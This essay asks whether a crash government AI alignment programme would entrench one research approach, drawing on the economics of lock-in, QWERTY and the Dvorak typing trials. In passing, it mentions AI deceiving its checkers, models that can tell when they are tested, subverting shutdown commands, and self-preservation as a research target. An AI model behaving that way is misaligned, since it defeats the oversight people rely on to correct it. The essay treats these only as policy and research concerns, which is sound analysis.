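# Would a crash government programme for AI safety lock in the wrong approach?

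## What is a crash programme for AI safety, and who wants one?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. Companies, universities, charities and a few governments fund research on it, but they spend relatively little. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), the policy researcher Philip Fox roughly estimated that worldwide spending was probably below $400 million a year in early 2025. Some people therefore want governments to mount a crash programme, meaning a research effort that is large for its field, centrally directed and run to a deadline. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

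Researchers don't agree on a method for alignment. They pursue several approaches, which are families of methods that share assumptions about what the problem is and what counts as progress. A government acting quickly would have to choose which approaches to fund, and it might entrench whichever looked best when funding began. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that people keep choosing an option because they chose it before, and modest incentives are no longer enough to make them switch.

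### Making AI safe and making it first

In American politics, "a Manhattan Project for AI" more often means a project to build advanced AI before anyone else does. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Writers in Lawfare accepted the aim but preferred a broader model than the Manhattan Project, like the Apollo Moon programme. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two co-authors rejected the idea itself. They argued that rivals would respond with hostile countermeasures if the United States tried to build a superweapon, Fortune (2025) reported.

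A project whose main aim is to build AGI can still take safety seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and lists continuous assessment of how hard alignment is proving among its top priorities. In such a project, alignment is a requirement for the system being built, whereas a crash programme for safety has alignment as its main goal. This difference affects lock-in because managers who have to finish a system will prefer the alignment method that suits that system and its schedule.

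### The approaches a programme could back

Companies align their current models mainly by training on feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model to predict what raters will like. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Developers also write down principles for a model to learn, and another model can grade answers against that text in place of some human raters. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution as examples. These methods work well enough to support commercial products, but raters reward what looks good to them, and a rater who cannot follow a long program or a scientific plan cannot judge its quality.

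Scalable oversight tries to address that weakness by using AI to help people supervise stronger systems. One model might search another's answer for mistakes and show a human judge where to look, or two models might argue opposite sides in front of the judge. Researchers hope that checking an answer will stay easier than producing one, so that people with weaker but trustworthy tools can supervise a stronger system, and each generation of AI can help check the next. Much depends on whether the helper models are honest and whether they share the blind spots of the system they are checking.

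Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings, which are an enormous quantity of unlabelled numbers. If they succeed, a checker could find a deceptive plan inside a model before the model acted on it. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe an Anthropic method that translates some of this internal activity into ordinary sentences but requires a lot of computing.

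A smaller group works on mathematical theory and formal guarantees. Some try to define exactly what it means for an agent to have a goal or accept correction. Others want to prove that a system will stay within stated limits, given stated assumptions. Such a proof would cover untested situations, but someone would first have to write "what the user intended" as a formula. The proof would also have to apply to networks of learned numbers that no engineer designed line by line.

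A company can train a model on feedback, use AI helpers to collect that feedback and inspect the model's internals afterwards, so backing one approach does not mean abandoning the others. But the approaches compete for researchers and computing time, and their supporters do not accept the same evidence. People who train on feedback are impressed when a model behaves well on a test, while people who suspect that the model can tell it is being tested find the same result worrying. A theorist may have no results for years. A funding panel that insisted on one kind of evidence would largely be choosing an approach, perhaps without realising it.

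### Hammond's Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal came from the economist Samuel Hammond, who made the case in Politico in May 2023 and expanded on it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond gave the project five functions:

1. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols.
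2. It would speed up the construction of government-owned data centres under the highest security, with no connection to outside networks.
3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside those secure facilities.
4. It would give academics and other outside scientists testbeds for studying the internals of large models.
5. It would provide a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use.

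Officials would sort research into tiers, much as biologists grade laboratories. Work with existing models could continue freely. Companies building models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have to disclose their plans and accept testing and outside audits. The largest training runs could happen only in the government's data centres.

Hammond's case that a crash programme is affordable rests on comparing GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $200 million at most, while the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in 2023 dollars, or 120 times as much. Several billion dollars would therefore have paid for training runs well beyond anything the companies were then attempting. The comparison is a fair measure of what a rich government can afford, but it doesn't show how much solving alignment would cost, which nobody knows.

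The plan also combines making AI safe with building powerful AI before anyone else does. Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies would find worth paying for, including some that researchers had reason to think dangerous. He saw this as the only way to learn what such models could do years before they reached the market. Researchers would also train some AIs to misbehave so they could study how that happens. A critic can reply that such a project creates the danger it is meant to prevent. Hammond accepted some of that risk because he thought it better to meet a hostile AI under controlled conditions than in the open.

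Apart from the secret ones, the data centres would serve primarily as a "jobs program" for interpretability. Hammond argued that the work is labour-intensive and that few outsiders have unrestricted access to large models or the computing power to test them. Early results were also thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for the 307,200 neurons (small computing units) of the much older GPT-2, and only about 1,000 explanations accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. That may well justify more money for interpretability. The plan matters for lock-in because it is the most detailed crash programme proposed, it favoured one approach from the start, and its main purchase, computing power, would do little for the theorists.

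Hammond wanted the leading alignment organisations to have significant input into the project's priorities, or to run it, so that government money did not crowd out or duplicate their work. This is sensible staffing advice, because these organisations know the subject. But the programme could also end up adopting the research preferences of whoever happened to be prominent when it began.

### Other calls for a programme

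In the same month, the sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis proposed a "San Francisco Project" in Salon, an international effort more ambitious than the Manhattan Project and devoted to the technical problem of building safe AI. Anthis was stricter than Hammond about purpose, arguing that the project had to stay on safety and alignment or it would become one more force pushing AI capabilities forward. The proposal was much looser about organisation. The project could be a single sealed facility for researchers and computers, large grants to university laboratories, or cash prizes, perhaps with a billion dollars for a complete solution. Only the sealed facility is clearly a crash programme as defined here. With a prize, contestants choose their own methods, although the judges still decide what counts as a solution.

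Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, started from the worry about narrowness. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary written around Donald Trump's return to office, he called for a Manhattan Project-style initiative to spend heavily on neglected, long-shot approaches to alignment and pursue several at once. On paper, this crash programme would not favour one approach. But someone would still have to decide which ideas are neglected because the field overlooked them and which because they are bad, and a deadline makes that harder. Rosenblatt also wanted the project to prioritise capabilities and alignment together, arguing that the best alignment research improves both.

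Fox's proposal for a government-backed Global Alignment Fund is mostly about how much to spend. If eleven countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for one, each put in 1% of what their governments spend on research and development, world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold. Fox left open whether the money should go to a central laboratory, to separate projects or to tax credits for companies. The article adds that a large push would be worth making even if it failed, since policymakers would then know that alignment might be unsolvable. But if the push had backed a single approach, policymakers would learn about that approach and rather little about whether alignment can be solved.

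A forum post called *Manhattan project for aligned AI* is more cautious about timing. It describes a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists, but expresses doubt that it could work under conditions like those at the time of writing. Scientists did not share an understanding of the problem and had no roadmap, so even 40 highly motivated and well-funded researchers would probably not solve it in a few years. The post recommends first doing research that helps the field converge on an approach, which a large effort could then scale up quickly. Rosenblatt, by contrast, would spend the money because the field has not yet found its method. If the post is right, a programme that starts too early will have no sound approach to scale up, and a well-timed one will begin after the field has done most of the work of narrowing its options.

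Frazier and Rozenshtein ask for less than a crash programme, but they share one of its premises, that the AI companies' research agendas are disjointed. They want Congress to supply coordination and money. Someone who fears lock-in would see the same disjointed agendas as a sign that several approaches are still being pursued.

Some people who think alignment is urgent favour plans other than a crash government programme. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) sorts these plans into two groups. The first seeks a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades, which could be used for alignment research, among other things. The second is a fallback if there is no pause. The leading companies would stop just short of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and use their lead of a few months to do alignment research with the help of their most advanced AIs. This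 second plan is also a crash effort, but its deadline is far shorter than any government has proposed, and the companies would choose the methods.

### What governments were doing by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government was running a crash programme for alignment. Britain's Alignment Project covered a similar subject, but it was a grants scheme and much smaller than a crash programme would be.

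The United States was spending on AI at something like the necessary scale, but for a different purpose. The White House order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In July, the White House published *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). A further package, which the American Institute of Physics put at $6 billion, followed on 8 October in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). AIP's summary in *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026) lists AI-powered research, computing facilities, faster doctoral training and experiments with research funding and peer review, but not alignment research.

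It is also absent from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. The bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. That supervision is the closest the summary comes to alignment, and it presumes that somebody already knows how to remove those capabilities. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

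A smaller bill does contain research money. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Brad Sherman, describes federal grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman speaks of spending "a few million", which is too little for a crash programme. But the bill still commits its money to one account of the danger, in which an AI acquires goals of its own. Researchers who worry more about AI systems following badly specified instructions too faithfully might struggle to qualify.

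Other American plans focused more on monitoring AI than on aligning it. In August the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, asked Congress for at least $84 million a year for the NIST centre that evaluates AI models. The new research programmes it proposed were for verification, meaning ways to check what others are doing with AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that NIST's evaluation work would benefit from more resources, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, according to Wasinger and Yang's *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026). A crash programme was therefore still a proposal, and its design was undecided.

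### Three questions in one

The fear that such a programme would lock in the wrong approach is justified only if three claims are all true. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%.

Whether a crash programme would favour one approach depends partly on its design. Hammond's plan leans towards interpretability, while Rosenblatt's is meant to avoid favouring any approach. It also depends on whether the programme keeps to its design when it faces a deadline, a budget committee and a director who has to show results.

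A good programme ought to concentrate money on the best method, so favouring one approach does harm only if it displaces a better one. The proper comparison is with the methods researchers would have developed without the programme, which may have been no better.

A crash programme would lock in the wrong approach only if its choice were hard to reverse. Research managers often back the wrong idea and drop it when it fails. A mistaken choice gets locked in when the failure goes undetected, or when the people, equipment and rules that have grown up around the method make it too difficult to abandon.

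## How can a worse technology win and stay in place?

People can entrench a poor option even when each of them chooses sensibly. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how this can happen with technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a tendency economists call increasing returns. It is common because most inventions start out crude, and people discover their faults and possibilities by using them. Cowan and Foray's *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning* (1995) gives the example of aircraft engineers, who became more willing to lengthen an existing design as years of flying gave them confidence in its structure. Trained users and shared tools also make a popular option more attractive to the next person.

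### When all adopters are alike

In Arthur's simplest example, which the economic historian Puffert reproduces in a survey of the subject, identical adopters choose one at a time between two options. Option A is worth 10 + 0.1n to the next adopter, where n is the number of people who have already adopted A. Option B is worth 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number who have already adopted B. B starts out worse but gains three times as much value from each adopter.

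| Earlier adopters of the same option | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter picks A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. For the second, A's payoff is 10.1, while B's is still 4 because nobody has used it and it has not improved. Everyone therefore picks A, each with slightly more reason than the last, and after 100 adoptions its payoff is 20 while B's is still 4. If everyone had picked B instead, its payoff after 30 adoptions would have equalled A's after 30, and after 100 it would have been 34.

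Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the size of the loss depends on whether early adopters benefit from later improvements. Early telephone buyers do, because they can call everyone who joins later. In that case, B is the better choice if more than 30 people will adopt. Arthur had in mind a different case, in which each adopter's payoff is fixed when they choose. B then gives the higher total payoff only after about 60 adoptions. With 100 adopters, the total is 1,495 for A and 1,885 for B, but the first 30 people would have to give up a combined 93 for the other 70 to gain 483.

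Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a company that owned B and foresaw the lock-in might prevent it by subsidising early adopters and recovering the money from later customers. Arthur's result therefore requires either that nobody knows how good B could become, or that nobody who knows can profit from it. Both are easier to imagine for a research method than for a consumer product, because a method often has no owner and nobody can look up what it will be worth after another hundred people have worked on it.

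Waiting makes the problem more expensive to fix. The subsidy needed to persuade an adopter to try B rises from just over 6 at the start to more than 16 after 100 adoptions of A.

### When adopters differ and arrive in random order

Everyone in that example prefers A at the start, so the winner is never in doubt. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) had already presented a model in which either option could win. Half of the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. Each person's old equipment wears out at an unpredictable time, and they replace it with whichever option is worth more to them at that moment and keep it.

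| | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. Before anyone has adopted either option, A is worth aR and B is worth bR to R adopters, and the corresponding values for S adopters are aS and bS. R adopters prefer A, so aR is greater than bR, and S adopters prefer B, so bS is greater than aS. Each earlier adoption of an option adds r to its value for R adopters and s to its value for S adopters. Under increasing returns, r and s are both positive.

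At first R adopters choose A and S adopters choose B. An S adopter will desert B once A pays more, which happens when

aS + s × nA > bS + s × nB

or, after rearranging, when

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

The left side is A's lead. The right side is the S adopters' initial preference for B, divided by how much each extra adoption is worth to them. By the same reasoning, an R adopter will desert A when B's lead is large enough:

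nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r.

In Puffert's numerical version, each type of adopter gets 10 from its favourite and 8 from the other option, plus 0.1 for every earlier adoption of the same option. A lead of 20 adoptions cancels the difference of 2. If 81 people have adopted A and 60 have adopted B, an S adopter, who prefers B, gets 16.1 from A and 16 from B, and so chooses A.

While neither lead is that large, each choice depends only on which type of adopter arrives next. An R adopter adds one to A's lead and an S adopter takes one away. Because the two are equally likely to arrive, A's lead follows a random walk, rising and falling like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Once the lead is large enough that S adopters choose A too, it grows with every arrival. The same happens for B if it gets far enough ahead. These two thresholds are called absorbing barriers because the walk cannot come back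 after reaching one. With an unlimited supply of adopters, the walk is certain to reach one of them, so eventually all new adopters choose the same option.

The chance that A wins follows from the fairness of the coin. A fair game leaves the expected lead unchanged, so the two possible final leads, each weighted by its probability, must average out to the starting lead of zero. Solving for the probability gives

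chance that A wins = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)].

A is more likely to win when R adopters are reluctant to leave it and S adopters switch to it easily. Suppose r and s are equal, R adopters value A at 4 more than B, and S adopters value B at only 2 more than A. The two groups together would be better off if A won, but the formula gives A a two-in-three chance, so B wins a third of the time despite being the worse option.

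### Buying a head start

Now suppose that the first technology to lead by ten adoptions wins. From an even start, A has a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 100 adoptions on average. If someone buys five adoptions of A before anybody else arrives, A only has to extend its lead by five, while B has to make up fifteen, so A's chance rises to 75%. Buying ten adoptions makes A certain to win.

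A crash programme buys adoptions in the same way. It pays research groups to work on a method, and their work produces tools, results and trained people. If these attract the next group, that group will add to the method's lead without being paid. Influencing a field may therefore cost much less than funding all of it. In the example, five bought adoptions shift the odds in a contest that continues for another 75 adoptions on average.

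The head start helps whether or not the buyer has picked the better option. A technical note called *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the model to unequal numbers of the two types of adopter. If 55% of adopters prefer A, everyone's preference is equally strong, and the barriers are still ten adoptions away, A wins about 88% of the time without intervention. If a government first buys five adoptions of B, B's chance of winning rises from about 12% to about 35%.

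A purchase can also rescue a good option that would otherwise have lost. Arthur recommended in 1983 that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, when a small intervention has the most effect. If B is already five adoptions ahead, buying five of A only restores even odds. If B has won and leads by 110, the buyer would need more than 100 adoptions to reopen the contest. But officials usually know least about the options early on, when their money has the most influence.

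In this model, the difference between the purchases matters more than their total. A government that bought five adoptions of each option would leave the odds at 50%. The government could also give one option an advantage before spending anything, because adopters may act on what they expect others to choose. Arthur concluded in the 1989 article that rational expectations of this kind can make lock-in more likely. A doctoral student who expects ten years of government grants for one method has a reason to learn it now, even if another looks more promising.

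In Arthur's simplified model, adopters choose once, cannot wait and cannot combine the options, whereas researchers can mix methods and change their minds. The comparison with a crash programme also depends on increasing returns. If a popular method became less rewarding to work on, perhaps because the easy discoveries had already been made, it would soon lose its head start.

### Why the type of returns matters

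Arthur's 1983 paper introduces increasing returns with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, even if it is the worse side. Small payments would not persuade individual drivers to switch, since they would be driving into oncoming traffic. Nobody could have predicted the result from the drivers' preferences, and a dog running into the road might have decided it.

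The island has the four properties Arthur found in the model: possible inefficiency, inflexibility, unpredictability and dependence on small events. Arthur used "small events" to mean anything an observer does not know about, such as the order in which R and S adopters arrive. Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options.

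None of the four properties is inevitable when technologies compete. Under constant returns, earlier adoptions don't change how much an adopter benefits from an option. R adopters always choose A and S adopters always choose B, so there is no barrier past which either type switches. The lead still fluctuates, but it shrinks as a share of total adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, or 1% of the market, so each option ends up with roughly half.

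Under diminishing returns, an option becomes less attractive as more people use it. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway, which becomes more expensive once power companies have used the good sites. Hydroelectric power and oil therefore share the market. In the model, R adopters switch to B when A gets too far ahead, which pushes the lead back towards zero. Mathematicians call the limits on this kind of random walk reflecting barriers.

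| | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters always avoid inferior choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small subsidy can always change later choices | No | Yes | No |
| An observer can predict the final market shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small events average out | Yes | Yes | No |

In this table, a choice is "inferior" only if it returns less than an option adopters passed over. Avoiding inferior choices doesn't guarantee the largest possible total return. Under increasing returns, an observer can still predict that one option will win, but not which one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott Page credits Arthur with showing that economists' belief that markets choose the best technology holds under constant or diminishing returns but can fail under increasing ones.

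Even under increasing returns, both options sometimes survive. If both stop improving before either has a decisive lead, the market behaves much as it would under constant returns, and the two can share it. Both can also survive if the lead needed to win over people who prefer the other option grows fast enough as the market grows, because then nobody ever switches.

Lasting differences between users can also keep a less efficient technology in use. Arthur describes two machines for spinning cotton, the ring frame and the mule, which shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but worked with only a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could handle a wider one. Manufacturers had access to different kinds of cotton, so some had good reason to keep the mule. A research method could survive in the same way if it solved a problem that the dominant method could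 not.

A contest may also run out of adopters before either option wins, which could matter in a small research field. If an option needs a ten-adoption lead to win and the two start even, the chance that either has won after 30 adopters is only about 14%. A five-adoption head start for A raises that chance to about 37%. The purchase therefore favours A and also gives B less time to catch up.

Research also differs from the basic model because working on a method does not guarantee that it will improve. Arthur briefly considered a version in which adoption only makes improvement more likely. He suggested that the small events would then be the discoveries, and that whether both options survived would depend on the details. An early breakthrough might give one method a decisive lead even though an equally good breakthrough was available for another.

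### QWERTY and the conditions for lock-in

Arthur's model explains how an option gets ahead. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used the typewriter keyboard to explain what keeps an option in place once it is ahead.

Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on an early typewriter in 1867. Its type bars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. If a bar stuck near the printing point, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce these jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout now known as QWERTY.

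QWERTY did not have much of a lead at the start of the 1880s, when there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Inventors were finding ways to avoid jams altogether, for example by putting the type on a revolving sleeve. Some of the new machines had a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

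David traced this to touch typing. It arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers had adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. David identified three conditions that together locked in the layout.

Typewriters and typists' training were interrelated, so neither employers nor typists could sensibly choose a keyboard without considering the other group. A typewriter was much less useful to an employer who could not find a typist trained on its layout, and typists had little use for their training if they could not find the right machine.

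The system also had economies of scale, so the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread. Each QWERTY machine an employer bought gave learners another reason to train on QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist gave employers another reason to buy the machine. These are Arthur's increasing returns, and David drew on the 1983 model to argue that early choices in such a process have the most influence.

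Finally, the investment in training was hard to reverse. Retraining typists was expensive, while new designs had made it cheap for manufacturers to change a keyboard. David argues that the manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists, whatever the merits of the two layouts. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as an alternative to the Ideal keyboard.

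A lock-in can outlast the equipment that started it, as it has with railways. As Puffert explains, George Stephenson took the standard gauge, or distance between rails, from the coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle. None of the original equipment is still in use, but railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so anything new has to fit what is already there. Connecting lines also gain from using the same gauge.

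Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that QWERTY is much worse than its rivals. David's account can still be right about how a standard becomes hard to leave, even if QWERTY did little harm.

In a later paper, David applied the idea of lock-in to economics itself. He suggested that economists resisted historical methods partly because they had already invested in learning other methods. David was an economic historian, so he had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Still, a research field can plausibly meet all three conditions for lock-in. Its members learn skills that take years to replace, they build tools and tests around those skills, and they find it easier to work on problems that their colleagues already understand.

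### Would a central authority choose better?

David blamed decentralised decisions for keeping typists on the wrong keyboard. A single decision-maker can also get stuck with a worse technology, so a crash programme could lock in the wrong approach even though its director can move everyone at once.

One reason a worse technology can stay in place is that people lose expertise when they switch. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled one rational person who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Each technology has a limit, so in the long run the person can keep improving only by moving to better ones. But each move sacrifices some expertise, and a bigger leap sacrifices more. The person may therefore stay with a worse technology to avoid a temporary fall in productivity. Because the model has only one person, this doesn't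 depend on a failure to coordinate.

Not knowing which technology is better creates a different problem. In a 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the economist Robin Cowan studied a central authority that must choose between technologies whose merits are uncertain. It uses one technology in each period, and each use both improves that technology and provides information about it. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull may win money and gives the gambler information about that machine, but not about the others. A good strategy balances playing the machine that looks best against testing machines that might be better.

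Cowan found that a central authority does better than an uncoordinated market, measured by the expected value of the whole series of choices. The authority can accept a poor result today to get information that will be useful later, which a private adopter has little reason to do. But even with complete control, it cannot guarantee that the better technology wins.

Suppose, for example, that a director knows method A succeeds in half of all trials. Method B succeeds in 60%, but the director doesn't know this and initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Because the director wants results soon, a success in each trial counts for 5% less than a success in the one before. The best strategy is to try B first, try it again if it fails, and switch to A if it fails a second time. After two failures, the director's best estimate of B's success rate is only 25%, and the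 information from another trial of B isn't worth the lower chance of success.

But a method that succeeds 60% of the time has a 16% chance of failing twice in a row. When that happens, the director permanently drops B, the better method, despite having made the best possible use of the evidence. More trials of A will not correct the mistake, because they provide no evidence about B. A more patient director would test B for longer, while one facing a pressing deadline has reason to give up sooner.

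In this example, bad results from A would not change the director's mind, because A's success rate is already known. If A were uncertain too, a run of bad results could send the director back to B. Cowan found that, without increasing returns, the authority can never know that it has eliminated a particular technology. With increasing returns it eventually can, because the favoured technology improves with use while the others do not, until even bad results from the favourite would not justify going back.

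Cowan's simulations suggest that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and make an inferior winner more likely. Both findings are conjectures supported by simulation, while the claim that the authority can end up with the worse option is proved. If they are right, a method that can be improved quickly is riskier to choose early, even though fast improvement is a good reason to concentrate money on it. Cowan gives the light water nuclear reactor as a real case.

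The result also depends on using only one technology at a time. A research director can pay for a small trial of B while most of the staff work on A, and keep learning about both. Cowan and Foray later argued that simulation and electronic networks were making it cheaper to keep alternatives available. The director would still have to fund a method that currently looks worse, and keep enough specialists working on it to give it a fair test.

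## Does lock-in to a worse technology really happen?

Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win, but not how often this happens. Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea, accept that old choices constrain new ones, as in any factory with durable machinery. But they doubt that people often stay with a worse technology when a better one is available, and they complain that economists make this strong claim look plausible by giving examples that support only weaker claims.

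### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees to separate the claims. They illustrate the degrees with the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and the eventual winner, VHS. The last column of the table gives three imaginary versions of that contest.

| Degree | What happened | Imaginary version |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, but no other choice would have been better | The formats were equally good, and buyers happened to settle on VHS |
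| Second | Another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the time | Betamax had more room to improve, but early buyers couldn't tell |
| Third | Another choice would have been better, and people had the knowledge and means to make it | Most buyers preferred Betamax, but none of them knew that the others did too |

Policy could have prevented only a third-degree error. In a first-degree case there is nothing to correct. In a second-degree case, officials would have had the same poor information as everyone else, so they could have avoided the mistake only by luck. A third-degree error requires that somebody could have brought about a better outcome, and Liebowitz and Margolis subtract the cost of doing so from the benefit. If moving every VHS owner to Betamax would cost more than the improvement is worth, staying with VHS is the right decision.

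Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree errors are rare because the owner of a better option can usually profit by subsidising its first users, as they argued about Arthur's example. The history of video recorders partly supports them. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Betamax could, and within months VHS was ahead. Puffert cites research suggesting that increasing returns still played a part, because manufacturers and distributors backed VHS when they saw others doing so. But increasing returns did not preserve Sony's early lead. The better product was unusually easy to recognise because buyers could read the recording time in an advertisement.

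David replied that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that the three degrees are of limited use for studying path dependence. Organizations and Markets' *Paul David on Path Dependence* (2007) quotes a later paper in which David agreed that the case for self-correcting markets deserved serious consideration, but added that "it ought not be accepted on faith". Puffert argues that the interesting cases mostly involve poor foresight, so setting second-degree errors aside leaves out much of path dependence's effect on an economy.

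Puffert's objection applies strongly to research, where ignorance is normal. A funder who backs the wrong method because nobody knows better has made a second-degree error, but the field is still left with the wrong method. The funder is sometimes to blame, though, because some ignorance is easy to remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis classify the lock-in in Cowan's model of competing technologies as third-degree, arguing that a planner who considered the value of experiments might have avoided it. By the same reasoning, a research director who skips an affordable trial of a rival method can't use ignorance as an excuse.

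### The typing trials

David's claim that the world uses the wrong keyboard depended partly on wartime trials by the US Navy. The trials suggested that the cost of retraining a typist on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, would be recovered within ten days.

In 1944 the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They started at 32 words a minute on QWERTY, and after 83 hours they typed 56 on the new layout, a gain of 75%. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account on MIT's website, Dvorak found that the typists needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, improved by 28% after extra training on QWERTY.

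Liebowitz and Margolis searched several national libraries for the Navy's report and eventually got a copy from Dvorak International. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they say they distrust it partly because nobody recorded how the Navy chose the typists. The Dvorak group also had newly overhauled machines and scored well above average for dexterity, but the report doesn't give the QWERTY group's dexterity scores or the condition of its machines.

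The experimenters also scored the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three typists had scored zero at the start. Averaging the early tests raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and cut its measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak also had a stake in the result because he owned the patent on his keyboard. He was serving as the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and a later investigator reported that he had run the experiment himself.

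That investigator was Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, commissioned him to repeat the comparison in 1956. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to regain their QWERTY speed. They then kept training on Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill trained on QWERTY, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong concluded that switching would never pay for itself. Within a few months of announcing the experiment, the government decided to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

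Strong's experiment is the better one because its matched group helps account for the fact that experienced typists get faster with almost any extra training. But it involved only 20 people, all of whom already knew QWERTY. It is good evidence about whether an office should retrain its staff, but much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Two later trials had no matched group. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours, and in a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained at most 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

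Other researchers have estimated the difference from the movements of hands and fingers. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) lists the three advantages for Dvorak that Liebowitz and Margolis found in such work: 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, told Puffert that the figure was about 10%.

A rough calculation shows why both sides can cite these numbers. Suppose a typist loses 100 hours of work to retraining and then types 5% faster. Recovering the loss takes 2,000 hours of typing, about a year for someone who types all day but eight years for someone who types an hour each working day. A beginner has no QWERTY skill to lose, so even a 2% advantage would be worth having if employers and machines were equally ready for either layout. But employers and machines are set up for QWERTY, which is the coordination problem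 David described.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Kay replied that in a competitive market even a product only 2% better should normally gain ground, so something must have been holding Dvorak back. On the evidence, QWERTY is probably a little worse for typing, but not by enough to make most trained typists switch. This is mild lock-in, and nobody has shown that it was a third-degree error.

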